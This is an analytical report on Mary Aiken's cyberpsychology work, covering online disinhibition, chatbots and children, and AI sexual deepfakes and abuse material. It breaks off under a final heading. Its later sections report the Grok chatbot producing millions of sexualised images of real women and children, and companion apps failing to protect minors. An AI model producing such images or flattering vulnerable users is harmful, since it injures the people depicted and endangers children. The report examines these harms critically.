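# Mary Aiken on generative AI, deepfakes and AI-enabled online harm

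## Aiken's account of behaviour online before generative AI, 2016 to 2022

Mary Aiken is an Irish academic in cyberpsychology, the study of how technology affects human behaviour. She specialises in forensic cyberpsychology, which deals with criminal, deviant and abnormal behaviour online. *The Cyber Effect* (Aiken, 2016) explains cyberpsychology to general readers and covers the darknet, internet addiction, child development, online romance and the future of artificial intelligence. She has advised Europol and INTERPOL, the European and international police organisations, on cybercrime.

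Most of Aiken's theory predates the wide use of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in large datasets. Her work from 2016 to 2022 is mainly about why people behave differently online, and she later applied its explanations to AI. Her later warnings concern particular misuses of generative AI: deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings made or altered with AI to imitate a real person; nudification, which is the use of AI to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexualised image; and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is made wholly or partly with AI.

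### From marketing to police advice

Aiken first encountered AI in the mid-1990s through a colleague's chatbot, Jabberwacky, while she was profiling consumers for an American marketing company. Digital marketing was starting up on the US West Coast at about the same time. In *Cybersecurity does not protect what it is to be human online*, an interview for the magazine The Psychologist, she told Rhodes (2021) that her training in psychology had not equipped her to understand what these technologies might do to people. In the late 1990s she came across the work of John Suler, one of the founders of cyberpsychology. She resigned and took a master's degree in cyberpsychology, then a doctorate in forensic cyberpsychology. Suler became her mentor, and the central idea in her account of behaviour online comes from him.

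By 2021 Aiken was professor of forensic cyberpsychology at the University of East London and had just become chair of a new cyberpsychology department at Capitol Technology University, in the Washington area. Capitol's staff page, *Dr. Mary Aiken*, also lists her as a member of INTERPOL's Global Cybercrime Expert Group and an academic adviser to Europol's European Cybercrime Centre. A newer biography, Paladin Capital Group's *Mary Aiken, PhD*, lists her as a member of Europol's Advisory Group on Research & Development. Paladin is an investor, and Aiken is its chief scientist for Safety Tech, products meant to protect people from harm online. In 2013, according to the Wilson Center's *Mary Aiken*, she co-led a White House research team on technology and human trafficking. Her research in 2021, she told Rhodes, included a European project with five million euros of funding that was surveying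 8,000 young people in eight EU countries to find out what draws them into cybercrime.

Because Aiken's theory draws on this work on offenders, she tends to generalise from the worst cases. Reviewers of *The Cyber Effect* disagreed about whether that was a strength. Her website's page for the book reprints favourable reviews from the British press and a passage from chapter 9 that looks ahead to the 2020s. In it, Aiken pictured people alone in smart homes, children in face-covering helmets, a sense of self split across a dozen social networks, and workers competing with robots for jobs. She did not mention fabricated images of real people. Some of what she pictured came about and some did not, but the predictions are too vague to score.

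Gráinne Kirwan, who lectures in cyberpsychology in Dún Laoghaire, was less convinced by the book than the newspapers were. In *A battle cry echoing from media portals* (The Psychologist, 2017), Kirwan granted that it was accessible and might alert parents to threats, but found that it included very little of the field's two decades of research. According to Kirwan, Aiken repeatedly lamented the lack of studies, then filled the gap with personal observation and cases from the news. Kirwan also thought the book was one-sided. Aiken had defended its emphasis on harm as a counterweight to positive messages from marketing departments, but Kirwan replied that popular psychology books already leaned towards harm. Kirwan's criticism of the book's method also applies to much of what Aiken published in 2018.

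### Anonymity, disinhibition and amplification

Aiken starts from the idea that cyberspace is a place. In *Manipulating Fast, and Slow*, a policy brief for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Aiken (2018) drew this idea from environmental psychology, whose founders held that physical and social settings shape what people do. She read NATO's 2016 recognition of cyberspace as a domain of operations as official acknowledgement that it is a place. If settings shape behaviour, the same person can behave differently in the street and on a forum without any change of character.

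She set out the rest of the mechanism most clearly in a blog post on mass killings that the Wilson Center (2018) published a couple of months before the brief. It opens with what she calls the "single irrefutable fact" of her research, that when technology meets a basic human tendency, the tendency grows stronger and faster. Several things then happen in sequence.

Aiken's account begins with anonymity. People who do not expect anyone to identify them feel less answerable for what they do, and she often compares being anonymous to wearing a cloak of invisibility. Anonymity contributes to the online disinhibition effect, the tendency of people to do and say things online that they would not face to face. Aiken likens this effect to being drunk, in that people lose judgement and restraint. She says anonymity is only part of the cause, but she tends to leave out this qualification when she discusses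 remedies.

Aiken also describes what she calls online syndication, in which people with extreme or marginal interests find one another with a few clicks. Such meetings once depended on chance and on living nearby. She applies the idea to sex offenders, extremists and young people who harm themselves.

Search engines and social feeds are designed to select material that matches what a person has already looked for, so the person keeps seeing the same view. Aiken points out that such a filter bubble is harmless enough if it strengthens somebody's wish to exercise, but dangerous if it strengthens disturbed thinking. She argues that in a group of like-minded people, this speeds up "norming", the psychologist Bruce Tuckman's word for the stage at which a group settles its standards of conduct. Behaviour that people offline would discourage then starts to look ordinary.

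Her main illustration is Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in Isla Vista, California. Rodger had written of finding an online community "just like me" that confirmed his theories about women. Nearly four years later, Alek Minassian reportedly praised Rodger on Facebook shortly before driving a van into pedestrians in Toronto, killing ten. Both cases fit the sequence closely. But Aiken picked them because they ended in murder, and she has no figure for how many people read the same forums and hurt nobody, so the cases cannot show how much each step added to the risk. Her conclusion, that the process is a significant contributory factor, is more modest than her opening rule.

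### Protecting systems and protecting people

Aiken's complaint about the security industry rests on a model of cyberspace from the American military. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018) divides cyberspace into three layers:

- The physical network layer is the hardware: computers, storage, cables and wireless links.
- The logical network layer is what the code makes of that hardware. A website may sit on servers in several countries and still have a single address.
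- The cyber-persona layer consists of user accounts and their relationships to one another.

In *Human-Centred Security*, an undated European Business Magazine interview from after the release of ChatGPT, Aiken said that cybersecurity has been very good at the physical and logical layers. But she said most attacks depend on social engineering (tricking people into handing over access or information), which is a matter of psychology. She described the cyber persona as "us, the humans".

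The military definition is narrower than that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a cyber persona as an account, "whether human or automated". One person may run several accounts, a group of hackers may share one, and a program may operate one. So the doctrine does not make human beings a layer of cyberspace, and Aiken's description leaves out the automated accounts that the doctrine's definition includes. Her argument about neglect can still hold without the model.

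She put it more simply to Rhodes: "your data is never going to suffer from low self-esteem". Cybersecurity protects information, networks and systems, but the people who use them also need protection from harmful content and contact. In *The Cyber Blue Line*, a position paper for Europol, Aiken and Amann (2021) suggested that decades of attention to systems had contributed to a gap in protection. Philipp Amann was then a senior official at Europol's cybercrime centre. He and Aiken also described a market where criminals buy ready-made tools, so that a novice can launch an attack far beyond his own ability. They asked for a clear distinction between teenagers who send one another sexual images and serious sex offenders.

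It is hard to say how far security has neglected people, since neither the interview nor the Europol paper gives a figure. Many information campaigns do tell people not to click on suspicious links. Aiken told European Business Magazine that the campaigns she has led go deeper, by analysing the emotions that fraudulent messages exploit. Both kinds of campaign, however, aim to stop people from handing over sensitive information. Her distinction holds up well for harms that involve no breach of data, such as classmates humiliating a teenager online.

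Aiken told Rhodes that her team had reviewed the evidence on risks to minors for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The researchers found no consensus on what counts as a risk or a harm, and found that correlation was hard to separate from causation. They concluded that ranking the harms was not feasible, and drew up a framework that mapped benefits alongside risks. These conclusions are much more cautious than the 2018 blog post.

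### The Wilson Center brief on elections

In *Manipulating Fast, and Slow*, Aiken applied the same mechanism to voters. The title plays on a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described two modes of thought. System 1 is fast, intuitive and emotional. System 2 is slower and more logical, but much of the time it makes little effort and accepts what System 1 suggests. Impressions that System 2 accepts can become beliefs, and impulses it accepts can become voluntary acts.

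Aiken used this to build a model of manipulation. In it, operatives harvest a person's data and draw up a psychological profile. They then supply impressions suited to System 1 and keep the target inside filter bubbles, where search results and social feeds repeat the message. Like-minded contacts make the message seem normal. If System 2 does not reject the impressions, they may become beliefs and lead to an action such as a vote. She added that a campaign could use "machine intelligence" to do this to a whole population.

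It is a thought experiment, which Aiken introduces with the words "let's imagine". She reports no experiment on voters, no platform data, and no estimate of how many votes such a campaign might move. In the model, algorithms only repeat and strengthen what someone else has shown the target. She does not describe how a ranking system selects material. For the claim that algorithms can reinforce extreme beliefs, she cites her own blog post on mass killings, which relies on cases like Rodger's.

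Aiken offers a historical precedent from the 1950s, when advertisers in a cinema supposedly flashed messages about Coca-Cola and popcorn to 45,699 filmgoers, for a three-thousandth of a second every five seconds. Sales reportedly rose by 18 and 58 per cent respectively. The handbook from which she takes the story gives the increases only as reports, and she does not ask whether anyone repeated the result. The comparison is loose in any case, because filmgoers could not see the messages, whereas viewers can see a recommended video but not the reason it was recommended.

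The real elections Aiken discusses offer mixed evidence. On the American election of 2016, she noted that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed with the intelligence agencies that Moscow had sought to interfere, but she thought the inquiry too fixed on Russia. She argued that someone can plant digital evidence, as a murderer might plant a bloodied glove, and called this cyber staging. In Germany in 2017 there was reportedly little or no interference, perhaps because Germans trust traditional news and distrust what they read on social media. In Mexico in 2018, analysts estimated that about 18 per cent of Twitter content came from bots or paid influencers. Andrés Manuel López Obrador nevertheless won by a landslide, after his team had organised some 400,000 volunteers to spread its material. Aiken took this as a victory for fair play, but it could as easily be evidence that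 heavy use of bots does not decide an election, which would count against her model.

The brief ends by calling for transparency and for a debate on "nonymous" protocols, the opposite of anonymous ones. Aiken wrote that the answers lay mostly in dealing with anonymity. Three years later, Aiken and Amann disputed the view that online anonymity is a fundamental right, calling it "an invention of the Internet". Anonymous pamphlets are much older than the internet, so the phrase does not settle whether people should have a right to speak without giving their names. The proposal also assumes that anonymity is the main reason people behave badly online, an assumption psychologists have tested.

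### How well research supports the disinhibition effect

In *The online disinhibition effect*, the original statement of the effect, Suler (2004) limited the claim to "some people", who disclose more or act out more online than they would in person, and wrote that personality influences how far they go. He named six factors that work together. Four are anonymity, invisibility, the delay between message and reply, and the loss of visible signs of authority. The other two happen in the imagination: readers invent a voice and character for the other person, and may come to treat the online world as a kind of game. Psychologists distinguish toxic disinhibition, such as abuse, from benign disinhibition, which leads people to confide in strangers or help them.

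Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012), in *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, tried to separate the effects of some of these factors. They recruited 142 students at two Israeli institutions, half men and half women, and varied whether participants were anonymous, whether they were visible and whether they had eye contact, in all eight combinations. The researchers then measured flaming, meaning hostile expressions such as insults, threats and swearing. Lack of eye contact was the chief contributor. Anonymity, which they had expected to matter most, had no significant effect by itself, though it did make a difference in combination with eye contact. With about 18 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of anonymity. Still, the researchers concluded that their field's overwhelming attention to anonymity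 appeared to be misplaced.

A larger challenge is that going online may not change people at all. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested the popular idea that human psychology is built for face-to-face meetings and goes wrong in impersonal discussions. They ran eight studies with 8,434 participants in total, using surveys in more than one country and behavioural experiments, and found little support for the idea. The hostile people were mostly those with a strong drive for status, and they were just as hostile offline. Online discussions seem worse partly because more people can see their hostility. Bor's group has since extended the work to 30 countries, and Bor told PsyPost, in *Social media users tend to face more political hostility in less democratic and more unequal countries*, that for such people the internet is "just another domain where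 they can be hostile".

These findings cover political argument and may not apply to fraud or sexual abuse. On political argument, they weaken Aiken's claim that behaviour changes online. Her claim about amplification holds up better, because a platform that shows one man's abuse to thousands of people has amplified it whether or not it changed his behaviour.

Other research gives more support to the online disinhibition effect. *Online disinhibition mediates the relationship between emotion regulation difficulties and uncivil communication* (2024) reviews earlier work and concludes that many of Suler's factors increase incivility. In *Greater toxic online disinhibition and lower consistent online self-presentation contribute to the perpetration of cyber dating abuse* (2026), toxic disinhibition was the strongest predictor of abuse between partners, with a medium effect size. That study is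 correlational, so it cannot show whether disinhibition leads to abuse or whether abusive people are less inhibited online. Partners also know each other's identities, so the study is poorly suited to supporting a theory that relies on anonymity.

China's real-name system for internet users is closer to a test of Aiken's remedy. *Why individuals with trait anger and revenge motivation are more likely to engage in cyberbullying perpetration?* (2025) reported that toxic disinhibition still strengthened the link between an angry temperament and cyberbullying there. The researchers suggest that online, the other person feels less present and the consequences feel more distant. Requiring real names would do little to make the other person feel more present, and may not do much to make the consequences feel closer.

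## Chatbots, AI companions and young people, 2023 to 2026

Aiken sounds calmer about chatbots than about most things online. When European Business Magazine asked her how leaders should handle the psychological risks of AI, she began by saying that such technologies had brought "a lot of false dawns and a lot of moral panics". She said ChatGPT had excited everyone, but chatbots were decades old, and gave as examples ELIZA, from the 1960s, and Jabberwacky, which she worked on in the 1990s. She then argued that the fear of AI replacing people is based on a mistake, and that machines should extend human intelligence.

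### What happened to ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who encouraged therapists to reflect a client's words back. The program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and applied a rule that turned it into a question or prompt. If no rule fitted, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on", according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*. People still held long conversations with it that sounded much like therapy.

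Aiken tells this story well but gets the ending wrong. She says colleagues in the laboratory began confessing things to ELIZA, its inventor was horrified, and the program "was shut down very quickly". Weizenbaum was alarmed, and Salon (2023) quotes his later remark that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But he did not suppress ELIZA; he published a description of how it worked in 1966, and other programmers wrote their own versions. According to Berry in *The Limits of Computation*, it still inspires imitations. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, included it in a test of whether people could tell chatbots from humans. Nazzal reports in *Her Name Was ELIZA* that people took it for a human in 27 per cent of conversations, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 41 per cent for GPT-4. Weizenbaum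 responded to what he had seen by becoming a public critic of AI, which is the subject of Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*.

The true ending supports Aiken's point better than the one she gives. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and must have known what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. If people confide in a machine even when they know it is one, a label saying "you are talking to an AI" will do little to stop them.

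Aiken described the history from ELIZA to ChatGPT as "continuous evolution". That fairly describes how people react to chatbots but understates how much the programs have changed. ELIZA applied the same rules to everyone, whereas an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant, has a personality that the user can choose or write, and tends to agree with whatever the user says. When discussing criminals in TechSpective's *Why the human factor is the new attack surface* (2025), Aiken asked readers to imagine a malicious AI with the power of GPT that "adapts as fast as you do". A friendly chatbot can adapt just as quickly, so the comparison with ELIZA offers little reassurance.

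### Copying a brain and doing its work

Aiken argues against the fear of replacement by AI. She told European Business Magazine that "we barely understand how the human brain works", and that the idea of building something to "replicate or replace" it is therefore flawed.

Her premise is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon replicate a brain, since an engineer cannot deliberately copy a mechanism that nobody can describe. But it has little bearing on whether a machine can replace a brain by doing the same work in another way. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and chess programs beat the world champion without anyone having explained how a grandmaster thinks. The developers of a language model also start without a theory of thought. They train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve, and only partly understand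 the resulting system. By late 2026 such systems do skilled work in programming, mathematics and science, and their developers did not need an explanation of the brain to build them.

Two of Aiken's own statements also count against the argument. Later in the same answer, she said that quantum computing, combined with machine learning, might bring us close to "mimicking human intelligence", without saying that we would first have to understand the brain. In *The cyberpsychology of AI-enabled cybercrime*, a chapter for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, Aiken (2026) defined AI as systems that can perform tasks that typically require human intelligence. By that definition, whether AI makes a worker redundant depends on how well and cheaply it does the tasks, and whether an employer will trust it with them.

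Because we understand so little about the brain, we have no agreed way to tell whether a machine understands anyone. This may matter more for chatbots that people treat as friends. In *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions and found that most believed these systems could think or understand. The survey covered only users, who may be more likely than other teenagers to believe this. Still, the belief is not so strange, since Aiken's UNICRI chapter also describes language models as able to "understand" human-like language.

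### Intelligence augmentation

Aiken prefers the term "intelligence augmentation" to "artificial intelligence" and traces the idea to *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a 1960 paper by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. She called him a scientist from the 1950s, which is a small slip because he had been working on the problem for several years before the paper came out.

Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, converting it into comparable form and plotting graphs. He proposed that people should set the goals, supply the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. This is close to what Aiken means when she says augmentation puts the human at the centre.

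However, Licklider offers little support for Aiken's claim that machines cannot replace us. In the same paper, he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He proposed partnership for the interim, which he expected to be long and intellectually exciting.

Aiken still held this view in October 2025, when she told TechSpective that "the future lies in IA", with smart agents trained in human behaviour working alongside people as an extra layer of protection. Augmentation was still part of her case in February 2026, in the Hybrid Identity Protection Podcast's *Rethinking the Human Factor in Identity Security* (2026). This is sensible enough advice for an employer, but it gives no way to tell augmentation from replacement, and the same product can do both. A shy teenager might use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend, or might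 have the conversation with the chatbot instead and never speak to the friend.

Aiken does not discuss AI companions in her two fullest statements on AI in 2026, the UNICRI chapter and *Grok is a warning shot, not a one-off scandal*, an opinion article for the Irish news site The Journal.

### How many children confide in chatbots

Figures on children's use of AI companions vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) summarised a March 2026 report from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, which found that 79 per cent of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI companion or an AI assistant. Only 8 per cent, around 200,000 children, had used a companion, so citing the first figure for companions alone would overstate their use about tenfold.

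In the United States, Common Sense Media, a charity that studies children's use of technology, found that 72 per cent of teenagers had used AI companions, a figure discussed in Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* That is nine times the figure for Australian children, but differences in the ages covered and in what each survey counted as a companion probably explain much of the gap.

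Asking what children do with a chatbot is more useful than asking what kind it is. UTS reports that one in five of the Australian children who had used either kind turned to it daily for advice on matters such as physical health, feelings and mental health. Netsafe (2026), an online safety organisation, surveyed 1,202 young people in New Zealand and found that 30 per cent had used AI for advice or emotional support. British figures from November 2026 are lower, but the question was narrower. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 9 per cent of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to. More than half used them for homework or hobbies. Telecompaper also reported that 81 per cent of those aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reported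 that children were ahead of adults in taking up chatbots.

Much of the confiding probably happens in general-purpose assistants, which are not marketed as friends. Weizenbaum had not meant ELIZA to be a confidant for his colleagues either.

eSafety examined four AI companion apps, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that between July and September 2025 they lacked meaningful age checks, did not adequately protect children from sexually explicit content, and did not direct users who wrote about suicide or self-harm to live human help. eSafety reports that Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia and that the other three companies have made or promised changes. Chai's changes concern free access to its companions, Nomi's concern age checks, and Character.AI's concern both age checks and open-ended chat.

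### Evidence on effects

*Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* (Horváth, 2026), an article for a Hungarian website on children and screens, describes the largest recent study, which covered nearly 40,000 Canadian pupils in grades 4 to 12. Over a fifth had asked AI for emotional support or advice. Clinical-level emotional difficulties were twice as common among these pupils as among the rest. The gap narrowed but remained after the researchers adjusted for loneliness and other background factors.

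The association is strong and the sample is very large, but the researchers suspect that the children who turn to chatbots are the ones already struggling. If so, the figures would look much the same whether chatbots were making these children worse, helping them a little or having no effect. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same children over time or, better, compare groups randomly assigned to different chatbots.

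Horváth also cites an American survey in which about a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 had sought emotional advice from a chatbot, and nearly two thirds of those had told nobody about it. This secrecy is concerning even if the average effect turns out to be zero, because parents and teachers cannot correct bad advice they do not know about.

SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes an Uppsala University experiment on whom children choose to ask for answers. Researchers put 21 questions to children aged six and eight. For each question, the child could ask either a parent, who was in a nearby room and reachable by smartphone, or ChatGPT, which spoke from an iPad in a lively voice. Only the chosen source would answer. For questions about reading another person, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing, the children turned more often to ChatGPT.

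The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked a striking result afterwards. But a talking iPad is more of a novelty than a parent, and a forced choice in a laboratory is quite different from everyday life at home. The experiment did not test whether the answers helped or harmed the children.

The most serious allegations come from lawsuits. A Florida mother alleged that her 14-year-old son had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character before he died by suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death. A case like this can show that a product lacked a safeguard it should have had but, like the murder cases in Aiken's earlier work, it cannot show how common such harm is.

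Doctors have advised parents without waiting for better studies. *AI Chatbots* (2026), guidance from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, warns that AI companions "are not safe tools for children" and that teenagers with anxiety or depression may be especially vulnerable. This is a reasonable precaution, given what eSafety found in the apps and which children seem most likely to confide in a chatbot.

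### Britain's age limit for romantic chatbots

On 15 June 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a plan to ban under-16s from social media. The plan would also require "romantic companion" chatbots to enforce a minimum age of 18 and all other chatbots to restrict intimate functions for under-18s. The government intended to bring legislation to Parliament by the end of the year, and the first restrictions could take effect in spring 2027.

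Researchers at the University of Oxford's Department of Psychiatry had mixed views on the plan in the university's *Social media and AI chatbot limits for children*. Madeline Reinecke, who studies how people come to trust AI, called the age limit reasonable but said it addressed only a narrow part of the risk. Her adolescent co-researchers thought AI romance could be harmful but was unlikely to be. They worried more about relying on AI for emotional support, trusting answers because they sound expert, and losing skills through habitual use. Reinecke also noted that a 16-year-old in Britain may consent to sex and to medical treatment, but under the plan could not have a simulated romance with a chatbot. She knew of no conclusive evidence that the chatbot was the greater risk.

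The comparison with the age of consent is the weaker part of her case. A company can design a chatbot to keep a lonely teenager talking and run it for millions of teenagers at once, so a legislator might reasonably treat it more strictly than a relationship between two people. Her point about scope is stronger, and the usage figures support it. Her own proposal would restrict, for everyone under 16, the features that make AI systems seem human or keep users engaged, whether or not the product is romantic.

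Her colleague Holly Bear, who works on adolescent mental health, focused mainly on the social media ban. She argued that vulnerable children often find support on the same platforms where they encounter harm, and that an age limit changes when they start using those platforms but not what they find there. The same objection applies to chatbots, because a teenager who turns 18 would gain access to the same companion app, with the same tendency to agree with its users.

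Age limits also depend on age checks, which eSafety found inadequate in all four apps it examined. Aiken's general remedy is tiered identity assurance, which would make checks on age or identity stricter as the risk of an activity rises. This suits an app that sells sexual role-play, but it is harder to apply to a general assistant, because a child may start with homework and be asking about self-harm ten minutes later.

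## Sexual deepfakes, AI-generated abuse material and deepfake fraud in 2026

Aiken's two fullest statements on AI deal with fabricated images and fraud. She wrote the earlier one, the article in The Journal, in January 2026, while governments were still reacting to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI had built into the social network X.

### What Grok produced in nine days

At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photos of real people. Many told it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. A few days later, the account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", as Fatimah (2026) reported for Deutsche Welle in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*.

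The best counts of sexualised images made by Grok appear in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. The reporters estimated that at least 1.8 million of these sexualised women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its total is higher partly because it included men and children, and it counted swimwear as sexual.

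The same group estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It based this on 101 images in its sample, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and a definition that includes swimwear is wider than the legal one. Some of Grok's output was worse than swimwear, however. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes CSAM, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 (cited in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*).

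On 8 January X limited image-making to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images, and a week later it barred images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's X account then mostly stopped putting women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues, and the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

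### Predictable harm and the next tool along

Aiken treats Grok as one case of a general failure, in which a company gives consumers a powerful tool without strong guardrails and some of them use it to harass people. One prompt can produce hundreds of variants, and copies can reach several platforms before the victim knows about any of them. Police and regulators wait for a complaint before they investigate. Aiken concludes that harm on this scale is "a predictable outcome" of releasing such systems.

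The evidence for that conclusion is good. Demand for sexual deepfakes was already known. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found that in November 2023 one forum held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, viewed more than 1.5 billion times. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, although an estimated 83.5 million people used the chatbot each month by the end of the year. X never mentioned Grok in its risk reports, and in one of them it classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

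Weak guardrails are only part of the explanation, since the same model on an obscure website would presumably have done less damage. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that nudifying tools had existed before, but never with Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

Aiken also claims that restricting one tool moves users to others, so regulation aimed at one brand "will always fall short". Other tools certainly exist. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem on X goes much further than Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Anyone the public Grok account refused could also still use Grok's own app.

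But nobody has shown how many users moved. The number of public images fell sharply as soon as X asked people to pay, which is some evidence that many did not. Someone who joins a craze because it takes one line of text may not go looking for a specialist service. Aiken is right that action against one company cannot end the practice, but it could still prevent a large share of the abuse if most of it happens where it is easiest.

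### Where "99%" and "nearly 40%" come from

Aiken gives two percentages in the article and names no source for either. The first is an estimate that 99 per cent of sexually explicit deepfakes depict women and girls. It probably comes from a 2023 report by the cybersecurity firm Security Hero, which analysed 95,820 deepfake videos and reported that 99 per cent of the individuals targeted in deepfake pornography were women. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI* identified that report as the source when politicians in Northern Ireland used the same number.

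That finding is narrower than Aiken's sentence because it concerns people rather than items, covers videos but not still images, and refers to women without mentioning girls. Most of the pornographic videos were on dedicated sites. A 2019 report had found only women in the pornographic deepfakes it examined, so the two surveys agree about those sites.

Grok's users targeted a somewhat wider range of people. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53 per cent of some 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Minimal attire is a looser category than sexually explicit material, so this does not refute the 99 per cent figure for pornography sites, but it suggests that the figure should not be applied to every kind of sexualised image. The gender imbalance is still clear. Pandey (2026),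 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that among the AI-generated abuse images the IWF assessed in the first half of 2026, girls appeared in 98 per cent of those with a recorded age and gender.

Aiken's second figure is harder to trace. She writes that, according to "recent reports", nearly 40 per cent of accounts engaging with pornographic or sexually explicit content are anonymous. The closest match is in *User Anonymity on Twitter* (Peddinti, Ross and Cappos, 2017), which reports that 37.3 per cent of the followers of pornography accounts were anonymous. If this is her source, it is not recent, because the researchers chose the accounts in 2014.

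Peddinti, Ross and Cappos describe the method in their original 2014 paper, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You’re a Dog*. They hand-picked 50 Twitter accounts on sensitive subjects and 20 on ordinary ones, then paid online workers to judge whether each follower's profile contained a real-looking name. An account counted as anonymous if it had no first name, surname or web link. Across Twitter as a whole, 5.9 per cent of accounts were anonymous, so followers of pornography accounts were about six times as likely to hide their names.

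People may hide their names because they are embarrassed, and following a legal pornography account harms nobody. Aiken uses the percentage to support a claim about harmful behaviour, which the study did not measure. The study also found that a surprisingly large share of white supremacist accounts' followers gave full names, which is evidence against her claim. But anonymous users tweeted more and followed more accounts, which fits the idea that anonymity lowers inhibition. The UK government's *Report into the Connection between Abuse and Anonymity* describes the wider research as contested and notes that some abusers prefer identifiable accounts.

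### How much AI-generated abuse material there is

The IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported that analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. This finding dominated coverage in January. The increase of 26,362 per cent is so high largely because the 2024 count was so low, but the change is real. Convincing AI videos of this kind were rare in 2024, and a year later analysts were finding nine or ten a day.

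The total for all AI material grew far more slowly than the number of videos. In March, the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) revised the number of videos to 3,443 and put the total for realistic AI images and videos at 8,029, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Subtracting the videos leaves about 4,600 still images in 2025, compared with roughly 7,000 the year before, a fall of about a third if the counts are comparable.

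Image counts have since risen again. Pandey gives 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for the whole of 2025, and headlines about a 40 per cent rise are based on these figures. Some of the images showed children under two, according to the IWF. The rise is steep, but it looks more dramatic because 2025 was a low year for still images. All these numbers count only what analysts found and confirmed, which depends on where they looked.

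Aiken argues that this material "quickly" overwhelms moderators and police. They are plainly under strain. British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse, and HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* says that INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, handled nearly 4.8 million reports of suspected material in 2025, five and a half times as many as in 2024. The INHOPE total covers suspected material of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of the strain comes from AI. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, up 7 per cent, and one report can contain many images, so its 8,029 AI items were probably a small part of its analysts' work. AI is adding to an existing overload, and may become its main cause if AI-generated video keeps growing.

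She also writes that AI removes an offender's need for direct access to a child. That is true of physical access, but many of the images still involve real children. Vicky Young, who heads Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their own sexual behaviour, told the IWF that some are altered recordings of actual abuse, some are innocent photos that an offender has sexualised, and some are wholly synthetic. IWF analysts have seen offenders discuss hiding cameras to film children they know and turning the footage into AI videos.

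CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British children who believed somebody had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

### Engagement and extreme output

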